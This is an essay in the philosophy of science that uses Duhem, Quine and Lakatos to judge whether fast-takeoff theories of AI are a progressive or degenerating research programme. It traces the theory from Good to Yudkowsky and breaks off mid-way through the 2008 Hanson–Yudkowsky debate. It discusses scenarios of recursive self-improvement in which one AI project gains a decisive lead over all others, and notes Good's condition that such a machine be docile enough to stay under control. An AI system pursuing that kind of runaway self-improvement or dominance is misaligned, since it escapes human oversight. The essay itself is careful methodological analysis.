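# Fast-takeoff theories of AI judged by Lakatos's test: progressive or degenerating research programme?

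## Why a failed forecast does not show which assumption was wrong

Fast-takeoff theories of artificial intelligence (AI) concern what happens once AI systems can do the work of improving AI. AI research is intellectual work, so a system good enough at such work could help build a better system, which would do the same work better. If each round of this loop, called recursive self-improvement, makes the next one quicker, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time. This rise is the fast takeoff, and estimates of its length range from days to a year or two. Many versions of the theory add that the first project to enter the loop may gain a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core idea in 1965, and people have argued over it since.

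Much of AI's development so far has differed from what early fast-takeoff theorists described. AI improved largely because companies trained neural networks on more data with more computing power, and much less because of new insights into how thinking works. Useful AI reached a very large public before any takeoff, and the leading laboratories stayed close behind one another. Critics count these surprises against the theory. Its supporters mostly reply that the surprises affect side assumptions about how people would build AI or when the self-improvement loop would start, not the central claim. The problem of telling whether such a reply is reasonable or an excuse is much older than AI.

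### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of the problem in 1906. To test a hypothesis, a physicist derives a prediction from it and looks to see whether the predicted thing happens. But nobody, argued Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone. The derivation also needs a good deal of accepted theory, including the theory of the instruments. These further claims are auxiliary assumptions. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic as a schema, which in simplified form has T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

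If T and A, then O. But not O. Therefore not (T and A).

It follows that at least one member of the bundle is false. It does not follow that T is.

Duhem's own example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two suitably arranged beams should produce alternating light and dark bands. He saw no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim was compatible with the result if brightness depended on the average potential energy instead. Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who must guess the seat of an illness from the state of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take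 the watch apart.

Duhem thought this was true of physics but not of physiology. Gillies thinks Duhem was right to limit the claim but put the limit in the wrong place. Some claims can be tested more or less on their own. If an astronomer records enough positions of a planet and they do not lie on an ellipse, then Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses is wrong, and few other assumptions could be at fault.

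The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine recognised no such limit. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) held that experience tests science as a whole, and concluded that "Any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* develops his example of the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone determined to keep that belief despite seeing otherwise can conclude that they are mistaken about the street or, in a pinch, that they are hallucinating. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised, even the laws of logic.

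Writers often combine the two positions as the Duhem–Quine thesis. Gillies separates them and finds Quine's less plausible, because nineteenth-century astronomers needed many assumptions to calculate an orbit, but none about bees making honey. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, stresses that Quine's version concerns what logic permits and leaves open what is sensible. He uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a woman takes a pregnancy test. She may reasonably wonder whether hers is one of the occasional false results, but she would be unreasonable to change her mind about how reliable such tests are in general because of this one result, though logic does not forbid it. In a 1962 letter, Quine called the thesis, as he had used it, "probably trivial".

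Supporters of fast takeoff can keep their central claim after any surprise, but so can supporters of any other claim, and keeping it counts neither for nor against them. Duhem's modest version of the thesis is enough to show that they have a real choice about what to revise, so the debate has to be about whether they chose well.

Duhem left that judgement to what he called good sense. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot kept correcting the theory that light consists of particles in order to defend it. He gave up when Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, the reverse of what the theory implied. Duhem thought that logic did not compel Biot to stop, but that continuing would have shown a lack of good sense. But good sense is vague, and different people see what it requires at different times. Duhem's own record weakens his appeal to it. His philosophy allowed that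 physicists might one day have to replace Newton's mechanics, yet in 1915, as Gillies recounts, he condemned Einstein's relativity as an affront to common sense.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reconciled Newton's theory of gravity with one anomaly and later tried to do the same with another. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what a theory and its auxiliary assumptions jointly predict.

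The anomaly was the orbit of Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781. Over the following six decades, the planet strayed from its calculated path. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) puts the discrepancy at about 2 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had several possible explanations. The oldest sightings might be inaccurate, a comet might have struck Uranus, a thin medium might be slowing it down, or it might have a massive moon. Gravity might also work differently so far from the Sun. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that the solar system had seven planets. He calculated where an eighth would have to be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place on the night he received the letter, 23 September 1846.

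A hypothesis that rescues a theory can be good without being accurate in every part. Le Verrier was right that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, but he put Neptune at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the true figure is 30, and made it about twice as heavy as it is. The disturbance depended mainly on the ratio of Neptune's mass to the square of its distance, and Batygin and colleagues point out that he got this ratio much more nearly right than either quantity alone.

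Mercury was the next problem. Its closest point to the Sun moves forward slightly with each orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that the pull of the known planets left about 38 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) gives Simon Newcomb's improved figure of 1882 as 42.95 arcseconds, about an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later named Vulcan. At first the evidence seemed to support him. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported that he had watched a small dark body cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him and, in January 1860, announced the discovery.

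Other observers also reported seeing Vulcan in the following decades. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) lists the search for Vulcan among the reasons for the eclipse expeditions of 1901, 1905 and 1908. A total eclipse gives a few minutes in which a faint object near the Sun might be visible. The 1901 expedition, in Sumatra, searched with photographic plates instead of the naked eye, according to *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013). None of these efforts found a planet. Ni notes that attempts to adjust the law of gravity also failed, until Einstein derived Mercury's unexplained motion from general relativity in 1915. This time the false assumption was Newton's theory itself. A few opponents of relativity still went on promoting Vulcan.

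An astronomer in 1860 could hardly have known that Vulcan did not exist. If anything, the case for Vulcan was stronger than the case for Neptune had been in the summer of 1846, because Le Verrier had predicted both planets by the same method, the method had already led to Neptune, and an observer had reported seeing Vulcan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the two cases to show that Duhem's appeal to scientists' "good sense" gives very little help in deciding which assumption to reject, and this seems right.

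The mistake may also lie in the observation, and a discovery that seems to confirm a rescue may be luck. After Neptune was discovered, small discrepancies still seemed to remain in the orbits of the outer planets, and Percival Lowell inferred a "Planet X" of about seven times the Earth's mass. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto near the expected spot. This seemed to repeat the success with Neptune, but Pluto turned out to be some 3,200 times too light to have the supposed effect. The discrepancies were spurious, and disappeared when Voyager 2's flyby led to a half-percent correction to Neptune's mass. Batygin and colleagues, who proposed an undiscovered planet of their own, count Neptune as the only success among the planets that astronomers have inferred from odd orbits in the solar system.

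### Two camps and the same evidence

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI that does AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, describes two camps among the participants with strong views. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every domain, while the other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of people in some important respects. A key finding was that it will be hard to tell from evidence in advance which camp is right, because each holds assumptions that let it explain contrary evidence as temporary.

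The report shows how each side can account for evidence that seems to favour the other. AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To someone who expects slow progress, that looks like a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the software connecting the model to the computer is at fault, and that performance will catch up once it improves. The fast camp sees the growing share of research tasks that AI can do as acceleration, since each automated task helps to automate the next. The slow camp can answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, in which case quick progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

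The disagreement comes from different auxiliary assumptions about how automation spreads through research. One is that AI's boost to productivity starts at perhaps 20 percent and climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, because faster progress soon removes any bottlenecks. Another is that automation spreads just as far, but each round yields too little to drive the next, and progress fizzles out. A third, based on Amdahl's law from computer science, is that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less while other parts stay slow. A fourth is that the work itself may keep growing, so that people always find new tasks that AI cannot yet do. All four begin with AI taking over more of the work, so the increase in automation that everybody can see is poor evidence for any one of them against the rest.

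These are the considered views of experts at a meeting, who did not run a test. Toner and colleagues still think evidence could help, and they list things worth measuring. For example, if human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that resist automation, that would favour the view that the work keeps growing.

Jang's essay *Underdetermination at the frontier* (2026) connects the CSET report's finding to Duhem, Quine and Le Verrier's two planets. Jang thinks both camps are treating anomalies as scientists always have, and that both replies are reasonable on present evidence. In one heading, Jang claims that no evidence can settle the matter in advance, whereas the workshop only called this difficult. The claim is too strong, and Jang later grants that some evidence is better than other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes transient from permanent underdetermination.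 In the transient kind, the evidence available today doesn't decide between two theories, but later evidence will. The dispute over AI is transient, because either the loop will close or progress will level off. Jang worries that governments may learn which only when it is too late to prepare, whereas astronomers could wait 56 years for an explanation of Mercury's orbit.

### Refuted premises and untriggered conditionals

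Some surprises do show which assumption was wrong. Suppose an author assumed that AI would have little practical use until just before takeoff. The widespread use of AI without a takeoff refutes that assumption, much as planets observed off their predicted paths would refute Kepler's ellipses, and no later event can change that.

Other claims are conditional. "Once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress will speed up sharply" describes what follows a trigger, the condition that, according to the theory, must be met before takeoff begins. Until AI can do all that work, the absence of a takeoff counts neither for nor against the claim. Close competition between laboratories refutes the premise that one project would be far in front before takeoff, but it does not test the conditional claim that a small lead will become decisive after the trigger.

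Supporters of a conditional claim can protect it from refutation by denying that its condition was met. Newton's first law states that a body keeps its velocity if no net external force acts on it. According to a note to Gillies's chapter, Poincaré observed that anyone faced with an apparent exception can always suppose that invisible molecules were pushing the body, so the law is never tested. Supporters of fast takeoff could likewise raise the level of automation they say it requires each time AI takes over another part of research. This is tempting because automation comes in degrees, and Toner and colleagues report that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones. Sceptics can protect their own conditional claim, that a bottleneck will stop progress once the easy tasks run out, in the same way. If nobody has yet seen such a bottleneck, according to the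 CSET report, it may not exist or it may "not yet have begun to bite".

So it matters whether the trigger was part of the theory before the surprise or was added afterwards, and whether the theory's supporters will say beforehand what would count as the trigger occurring. Duhem also replied to Poincaré that a principle that no experiment can test in isolation still belongs to a larger system, and can fall with that system if the whole keeps failing. An untested conditional can therefore be judged partly by the record of the theory around it. That record can mislead, since Newton's theory had a superb one in 1860 and Vulcan did not exist. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later looked for a better guide, one that somebody could have used at the time to tell a Neptune from a Vulcan, without waiting for Galle's telescope or Einstein's equations.

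## Lakatos's test for rescuing a theory, 1934 to the 1970s

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper had already offered such a guide in 1934, in *Logik der Forschung* (*The Logic of Scientific Discovery*). He agreed with Duhem that a theorist can always save a theory by changing something else, and concluded that science needs a rule about which changes to allow. Under his rule, a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable if it makes the whole set of claims easier to refute. If it only explains away an awkward result, it is ad hoc, and an honest scientist does without it. Popper also wanted scientists to say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. He thought committed Marxists and Freudians refused to.

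Scientists who followed the rule would have abandoned some of their best theories. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, the nearer stars should shift a little against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody could see a shift, and Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for it to show, an excuse that nobody could check with the instruments of the time. Astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), and by then they had long taken the Earth's motion for granted. They also kept Newton's theory for decades while Mercury strayed from its calculated path.

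Lakatos thought the astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory, even though it turned out to be wrong. He had been a communist official in Hungary and then a prisoner of the regime he had helped to set up. He fled in 1956 and eventually joined the London School of Economics, by then an opponent of Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science. He therefore wanted that verdict before he had the test, which matters when he uses Marxism as an example.

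### Judging a programme instead of a theory

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos told a story about an imaginary astronomer who believes in Newton's theory and finds a planet off its predicted course. The astronomer blames an unseen second planet. When a bigger telescope fails to find it, he says that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he says that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite's instruments. Nobody finds the field either, but none of these failures forces him to reject Newton's theory.

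Popper asked whether and when the astronomer should have given up, while Lakatos asked what each change had added to the theory. He proposed judging a series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each version changes the previous one to deal with some anomaly and keeps whatever had survived testing. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version also predicts something new and unexpected. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of these predictions. Lakatos called a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. The imaginary astronomer does well on the theoretical half, since observers could look for and find a planet, a cloud or a field, but none of his predictions has been confirmed.

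Under Lakatos's test, each change to a theory must add a prediction, but observers need to confirm one only "every now and then".

What unites the versions of a theory is a hard core of claims that supporters have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, supporters change one of these assumptions rather than the core. Lakatos called this policy the negative heuristic. The core, the belt and the policies for developing them make up a research programme.

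A good programme also has a positive heuristic, a plan for improving the theory without waiting for anomalies. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet also pulls on the Sun, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls (the mathematics delayed him for years), set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. Anomalies prompted hardly any of these changes. He knew that the early versions were false, and knew roughly what would replace them.

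The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had a similar plan for the atom, and in 1913 he rescued his model of hydrogen in a way that passes Lakatos's test well. The model predicted which colours of light hydrogen gives off. But the astronomer Edward Pickering had found a further series of lines in the light of a star, and Alfred Fowler had produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Both thought the lines came from hydrogen, but Bohr's model did not predict them. Bohr said that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. If so, they should also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, and they did.

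Fowler accepted this but objected that the wavelengths were slightly wrong. Bohr's model implied that a certain constant for helium was exactly 4 times the one for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. Replacing the electron's mass *m* with *m*/(1 + *m*/*M*), where *M* is the mass of the nucleus, corrects for this and gives a ratio of 4.00163. Fowler conceded and soon joined the programme. Newton had made the same correction for the Sun, and Bohr could have made his without Fowler's prompting.

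On this account, only a better programme can defeat an existing one. "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory," Lakatos wrote. The rival must explain what the old programme explained, make additional predictions, and be right about some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he always held to this, since he seemed content for people to abandon Marxism whether or not anyone had a better theory of capitalism's future.

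### Three ways for a rescue to be ad hoc

Popper had used "ad hoc" for rescues that nobody could test independently. Lakatos thought that the word covered three different faults, and numbered them.

A change to a theory is ad hoc₁ if it predicts nothing new. For example, Galileo claimed that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which helped hide the conflict between a moving Earth and Aristotle's physics. According to Lakatos, this claim ruled out only what Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy already ruled out.

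A change is ad hoc₂ if it makes new predictions but observations confirm none of them. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, and may appear or vanish in a single event. Experimenters tested this prediction within about a year and found that energy was conserved every time.

A change has the remaining fault, ad hoc₃, when it has no connection with the programme's own plan. This fault is harder to identify because the change may still make new predictions, and some may come true. Lakatos's example is Max Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation from a hot body. It fitted the measurements, and even corrected them, but Planck had found it by trying expressions until one worked. He was unhappy with it, and on the day he stated it he began looking for a physical reason why it should hold. What he found became the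 start of quantum theory.

Lakatos needed this third category because his other conditions let anyone attach an unrelated prediction to a theory and take credit when it comes true. A believer in fast takeoff could add to the theory that the price of memory chips will rise next year. If the price rises, the new version has predicted more than the old one and part of the addition is confirmed, but the theory of takeoff is no better than before. Lakatos therefore required that a change follow from the positive heuristic. He admitted that this brought back some of the vagueness he disliked in Duhem.

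The numbered faults are easy to mix up. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and found no sign of it. George FitzGerald suggested that bodies shrink slightly in the direction in which they move through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper cited this as an untestable rescue, but several physicists had tested it by looking for other effects that the shrinking should have, and found none. So the rescue was ad hoc₂ rather than ad hoc₁, and Popper conceded this when the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed it out. The difference matters because FitzGerald took a risk and lost, while someone who makes an ad hoc₁ change takes no risk.

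### What makes a prediction novel

The test depends on the word "new". In 1970 Lakatos mostly meant new in time, so that a theory gets credit for facts people discover after it is proposed. He accepted the odd consequence that progress can depend on when the evidence arrives. If a physicist works out four successive versions of a theory after all the relevant evidence is in, the series shows no empirical progress, but it would have been progressive if the same evidence had come in between the versions.

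How much credit Bohr's model of hydrogen gets for novel predictions depends on how novelty is defined. The model implies a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines. Johann Balmer had found the formula for one series of lines in 1885, and Friedrich Paschen had found a second series in 1908. Physicists found three more after Bohr's paper, in 1914, 1922 and 1924. If a prediction is novel only when it comes before the discovery, Bohr gets credit for the last three series but not the first two.

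Lakatos was uneasy about this. He suggested that Bohr had in a sense predicted a different fact, about the energy levels of electrons, and that a newly interpreted fact should count as a new one. This seems too generous, because any theory, including Marxism or Freudianism, could then claim novelty by restating old facts in its own terms.

Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's in London, offered a better solution in *Why Did Einstein's Programme Supersede Lorentz's?* (1973). He counted a fact as novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theory's author set out to solve, even if the fact was already known. Astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for half a century when Einstein explained it, but the explanation still counts in favour of general relativity if he did not design the theory to fit Mercury.

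On this definition Bohr seems to get credit for Balmer's formula as well. He was trying to explain why atoms do not collapse, and Lakatos notes that he had not heard of the formula when he wrote the first version of his paper. But he heard of it early in 1913, before he finished the published version, and he later recalled that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw it. If the formula guided him to the theory, he loses the credit again, so the verdict on his theory depends on when he learned of the formula.

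John Worrall, another of Lakatos's colleagues, removed most of this dependence on biography. From 1978 onwards he argued that one should ask whether somebody needed the fact to fill in a part of the theory that was otherwise open. A straight line, for example, has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. Any two points will fix them, so the line's passing through those points is no evidence that the relationship is straight, but a third point tests it. Bohr's published theory gives the constant in Balmer's formula in terms of the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in other ways. The result was within about 6 percent of the observed value, as close as those measurements allowed. Bohr had not adjusted anything to get it, so on Worrall's account the agreement supports his theory, whatever he had read.

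Lakatos's essay included another condition from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that novelty is partly comparative, so a programme gets no credit for predicting what its rivals or common sense would lead one to expect anyway. Its example is the comet whose return Edmond Halley predicted with Newton's theory. Without that theory, astronomers might at best have noticed that a comet kept coming back, but they could not have predicted so exactly when and where it would appear.

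Judging a theory about the future of AI requires both Zahar's condition and the comparative one, because they exclude different things. Without the comparative condition, the theory's supporters could take credit for predicting faster chips, which nearly everyone expected. Zahar's condition prevents them from setting the date of takeoff from recent progress and then citing that progress as support.

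### Feyerabend's question about waiting

Lakatos wanted scientists to be patient with young programmes. He called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to insist on strict tests of a first version, because such versions may describe only simplified cases and it can take decades to derive anything testable from them. One of his examples was the physician William Prout's 1815 proposal that all atoms are made of hydrogen, so that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. But chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent much of the century improving the methods of purification. In 1860 Jean Stas, who had made some of the best measurements, declared the idea baseless. Natural chlorine is in fact a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which no chemical method of the time could separate. Ernest Rutherford and his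 colleagues worked out that such mixtures exist after 1910, while pursuing a quite different programme. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a good reason to drop Prout's idea.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos's, answered him in the same volume with the essay *Consolations for the Specialist*. He argued that if a degenerating programme may recover, its supporters may always wait a little longer for the recovery. The test rules something out only if it comes with a time limit. Lakatos gave none, and he couldn't have, because any limit short enough to be useful would have ended Prout's programme, which turned out to be largely right. Feyerabend, who thought that science neither has nor needs fixed rules, welcomed Lakatos as a fellow anarchist.

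Lakatos replied in 1971, in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*. He granted that one may stick to a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as one doesn't deny its poor record. It can be rational to take a risk, but not to deceive oneself about it, and he wanted the scores of competing programmes displayed publicly. He also thought that journal editors might refuse papers from people who persisted with a failing programme, and that foundations might refuse them money. But if it can be reasonable to persist, it is hard to see why those who do should lose their funding.

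Feyerabend was right that the test doesn't tell anyone when to abandon a programme. It can still show whether a programme is progressing or degenerating on a particular date, which is what a comparison of two programmes needs. It doesn't prove that a theory is true or false. By the early 1920s Bohr's programme was in decline, and physicists were patching it to fit each new measurement. In a formula for the light from two-atom molecules, they replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1) only because it worked. Lakatos calls the patch "sadly ad hoc", but it was correct, and physicists later derived it from the new quantum mechanics.

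### Laudan's defence of patches

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought Lakatos was wrong to hold such patches against a theory at all. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan described science as problem-solving and counted anomalies among the problems to be solved. On this view, a change that solves an anomaly without creating new problems improves the theory, even if it predicts nothing new. Laudan also separated two decisions that Lakatos had treated as one. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably work on one that has solved little if it has lately been solving problems quickly.

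Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Lecture 14*, tells his students that Laudan's and Lakatos's views are fairly similar and that he prefers Laudan's, although Lakatos's is more famous. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and working on it is useful, and it answers Feyerabend more neatly than Lakatos did. His defence of patches is less convincing when a patch takes no effort to produce. Marxists explained why wages rose, why the revolution came first in backward Russia, and why Hungarians rebelled against a socialist government. By Laudan's count, they solved three problems, but they could have produced explanations just as easily if wages had fallen and the revolution had begun in Germany. Laudan could object, often correctly, that such explanations create conceptual problems of their own, but he gave no scale for weighing those against the problems solved.

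Another of Laudan's objections is more serious for anyone using the test. Lakatos wrote as if the hard core stayed fixed, but Laudan thought that the central claims of real traditions change over time, so one generation may drop what the previous one regarded as essential. Lakatos conceded in a footnote that a core forms slowly, by trial and error, but he did not study how. A historian or supporter can therefore abuse the test by waiting to see which claims survive and then announcing that these were the core all along, so that no anomaly can count against it. An assessor can prevent this by taking the core from what supporters wrote before the anomaly appeared, and recording a loss if they later give up part of it.

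Lakatos liked to tell history as it should have happened and to put the facts in the footnotes. In his version, Prout knows about the anomalies and blames impure samples, whereas the real Prout simply claimed that chlorine's atomic weight was 36. This does no great harm in a lesson about method, but judging whether a prediction came before or after a change in a theory requires checking what people actually wrote and when.

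### Can a forecast of one event be a research programme?

All these examples come from theories about recurring events, whereas takeoff, if it comes, will probably happen once. Halley's forecast also concerned a single event, and he died before the comet returned, but people could judge Newton's theory in the meantime by checking its many other consequences. If a theory of takeoff predicted only the takeoff itself, there would be nothing to check beforehand. A supporter could always answer a doubter with "not yet", and confirmation would come too late to be of much use.

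The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with Marxism. Popper held that nobody can predict the broad course of history, and the later Lakatos probably agreed. If so, no progressive programme could predict the fate of capitalism. At best it could offer a conditional theory, such as the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality is likely to grow under capitalism unless something unexpected happens or people decide to prevent it. The claim that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do all of AI research has the same form, so the fact that it is conditional doesn't count against it. But it can't be tested as Piketty's mechanism could, against long records of wealth and income in several countries, because there is no record of past takeoffs.

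A theory about something nobody can yet observe may still have consequences that people can observe now. By the 1920s, physicists had found that when certain atomic nuclei decayed and emitted electrons, some of the energy seemed to go missing. Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries the missing energy away. This looked like an excuse. The particle had no charge and perhaps no mass, Paul Dirac was still mocking it in 1936, and nobody detected one until 1956. But if Pauli was right, the electrons' energy had to have a sharp upper limit, and nobody knew at the time whether it did. Measurements published in 1934 supported the limit, as Lakatos recounts. Bohr was unimpressed at first, because he thought a developed theory without strict conservation could also accommodate it.

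A theory of takeoff can qualify in the same way if it predicts what the self-improvement loop should look like while it is still incomplete. As AI takes over more of AI research, progress should speed up by more than it would if the remaining human work were a bottleneck. If the theory also predicts that one project will gain a decisive lead, the leader's advantage should begin to grow at some stated level of automation. Supporters have to state in advance how large these effects should be. A version that doesn't require anything unusual to happen until AI can do all of the work may be true, but it can't be called progressive until then.

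A positive heuristic would also help. Supporters of a theory that consists of a verbal argument have little idea what to work out next. Equations can make this clearer because everyone can see which simplifications have to be removed, as with Newton's model of a single planet.

### Five questions to ask of a revision

Lakatos's test, with Zahar's and Worrall's amendments, comes down to five questions about any single revision.

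1. *What was the anomaly?* It has to conflict with something that supporters had said or clearly implied, and not only with what critics took them to mean.
2. *What was changed, and when?* The answer should cite dated texts, and should say whether the change touched the hard core or only the protective belt. If the supposedly new assumption was in the theory before the anomaly, there was no revision.
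3. *What new observation did the change predict?* An observation that somebody used in making the change does not count, and neither does one that has no connection with the rest of the theory.
4. *Did rivals expect it too?* What matters is what the rivals had published by then, since they can also explain things after the event.
5. *Was it observed?* The possible answers are yes, no and not yet.

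The table applies the questions to Bohr's helium and to the Marxist theory of imperialism. Lakatos listed this theory among the explanations that Marxists had invented after the event, in another work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He did not say whose version he meant, so the table uses Lenin's, the best known.

| Question | Bohr on helium | Lenin on imperialism |
|---|---|---|
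| Anomaly | Lines that observers credited to hydrogen, and that Bohr's model of hydrogen did not allow | Workers in industrial countries grew richer, when Marxists had expected them to grow poorer |
| Change and date | The lines come from helium that has lost an electron (1913) | Profits from the colonies allow employers to pay some workers more (1916) |
| New prediction | The same lines in a tube without hydrogen | Wars between the colonial powers |
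| Did rivals expect it? | No | Partly: the liberal J. A. Hobson had blamed surplus capital for colonial rivalry in 1902 |
| Observed? | Yes, in 1913 | Yes, but the First World War was already two years old |

A revision whose prediction has not yet been tested needs the most care to judge. It is theoretically progressive in Lakatos's sense, and calling it an excuse would be unfair. But its supporters should give a date, or at least a level of automation, by which they expect to see the result. They can set this limit for their own forecast even though Feyerabend was right that no philosopher can set one for every theory.

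## The theory as first written, 1965 to 2014

We need a dated original to tell when the theory of fast takeoff was revised, but the theory has no single founding text. Good stated the central argument in 1959 and again in 1965. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added most of the detail in 2008 and 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the theory its best-known form in 2014. They reached similar conclusions from different assumptions.

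### Good's argument

Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that once somebody designs a good enough machine, people can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. In 1965 he set out the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

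1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

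The fuller passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993), makes the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A machine may design a better one, but the improvement could be small or slow. Suppose each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first is 1, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2, so progress levels off even though every machine designs a better one. Good also needed to assume that the gains don't shrink too fast or take too long to find, and the argument over takeoff has mostly been about that assumption.

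The 1965 version has a very demanding trigger, a machine that outdoes everybody at everything. Good's argument makes this sufficient for the explosion but not necessary, and in 1959 he had asked only for a machine that was "good enough". Neither version requires a program that rewrites its own code. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected that it would have to be "ultraparallel", doing very many operations at once. He thought machines would design the later ones on principles he couldn't guess. If the theory is dated from 1965, then, the success of large neural networks is hardly an anomaly for it.

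Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which refuted his assumption about timing but left his conditional claim untested. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found, later wrote that it did not know exactly when the explosion would happen, and Bostrom said that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Their caution was sensible given how little anyone knew, but in Lakatos's terms the theory lost some content, because it no longer included a date that could turn out to be wrong.

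### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog where both wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Judging from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the ones that came with farming and industry, Hanson thought the next might take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling somewhere between weekly and monthly. They disagreed about whether a single AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

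Yudkowsky began from a pattern he saw in history. Natural selection produced brains, which did not redesign natural selection, and human brains then produced science and technology without rewiring themselves. With rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, the process or mind making the improvements stayed much the same while its products got better. An AI that could redesign itself would break the pattern, because what it produced would be better at making further improvements.

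He illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it in more bonds, the income is proportional to what has already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human progress was already roughly exponential with unchanging brains, so using that progress to improve the brains should make growth faster than exponential.

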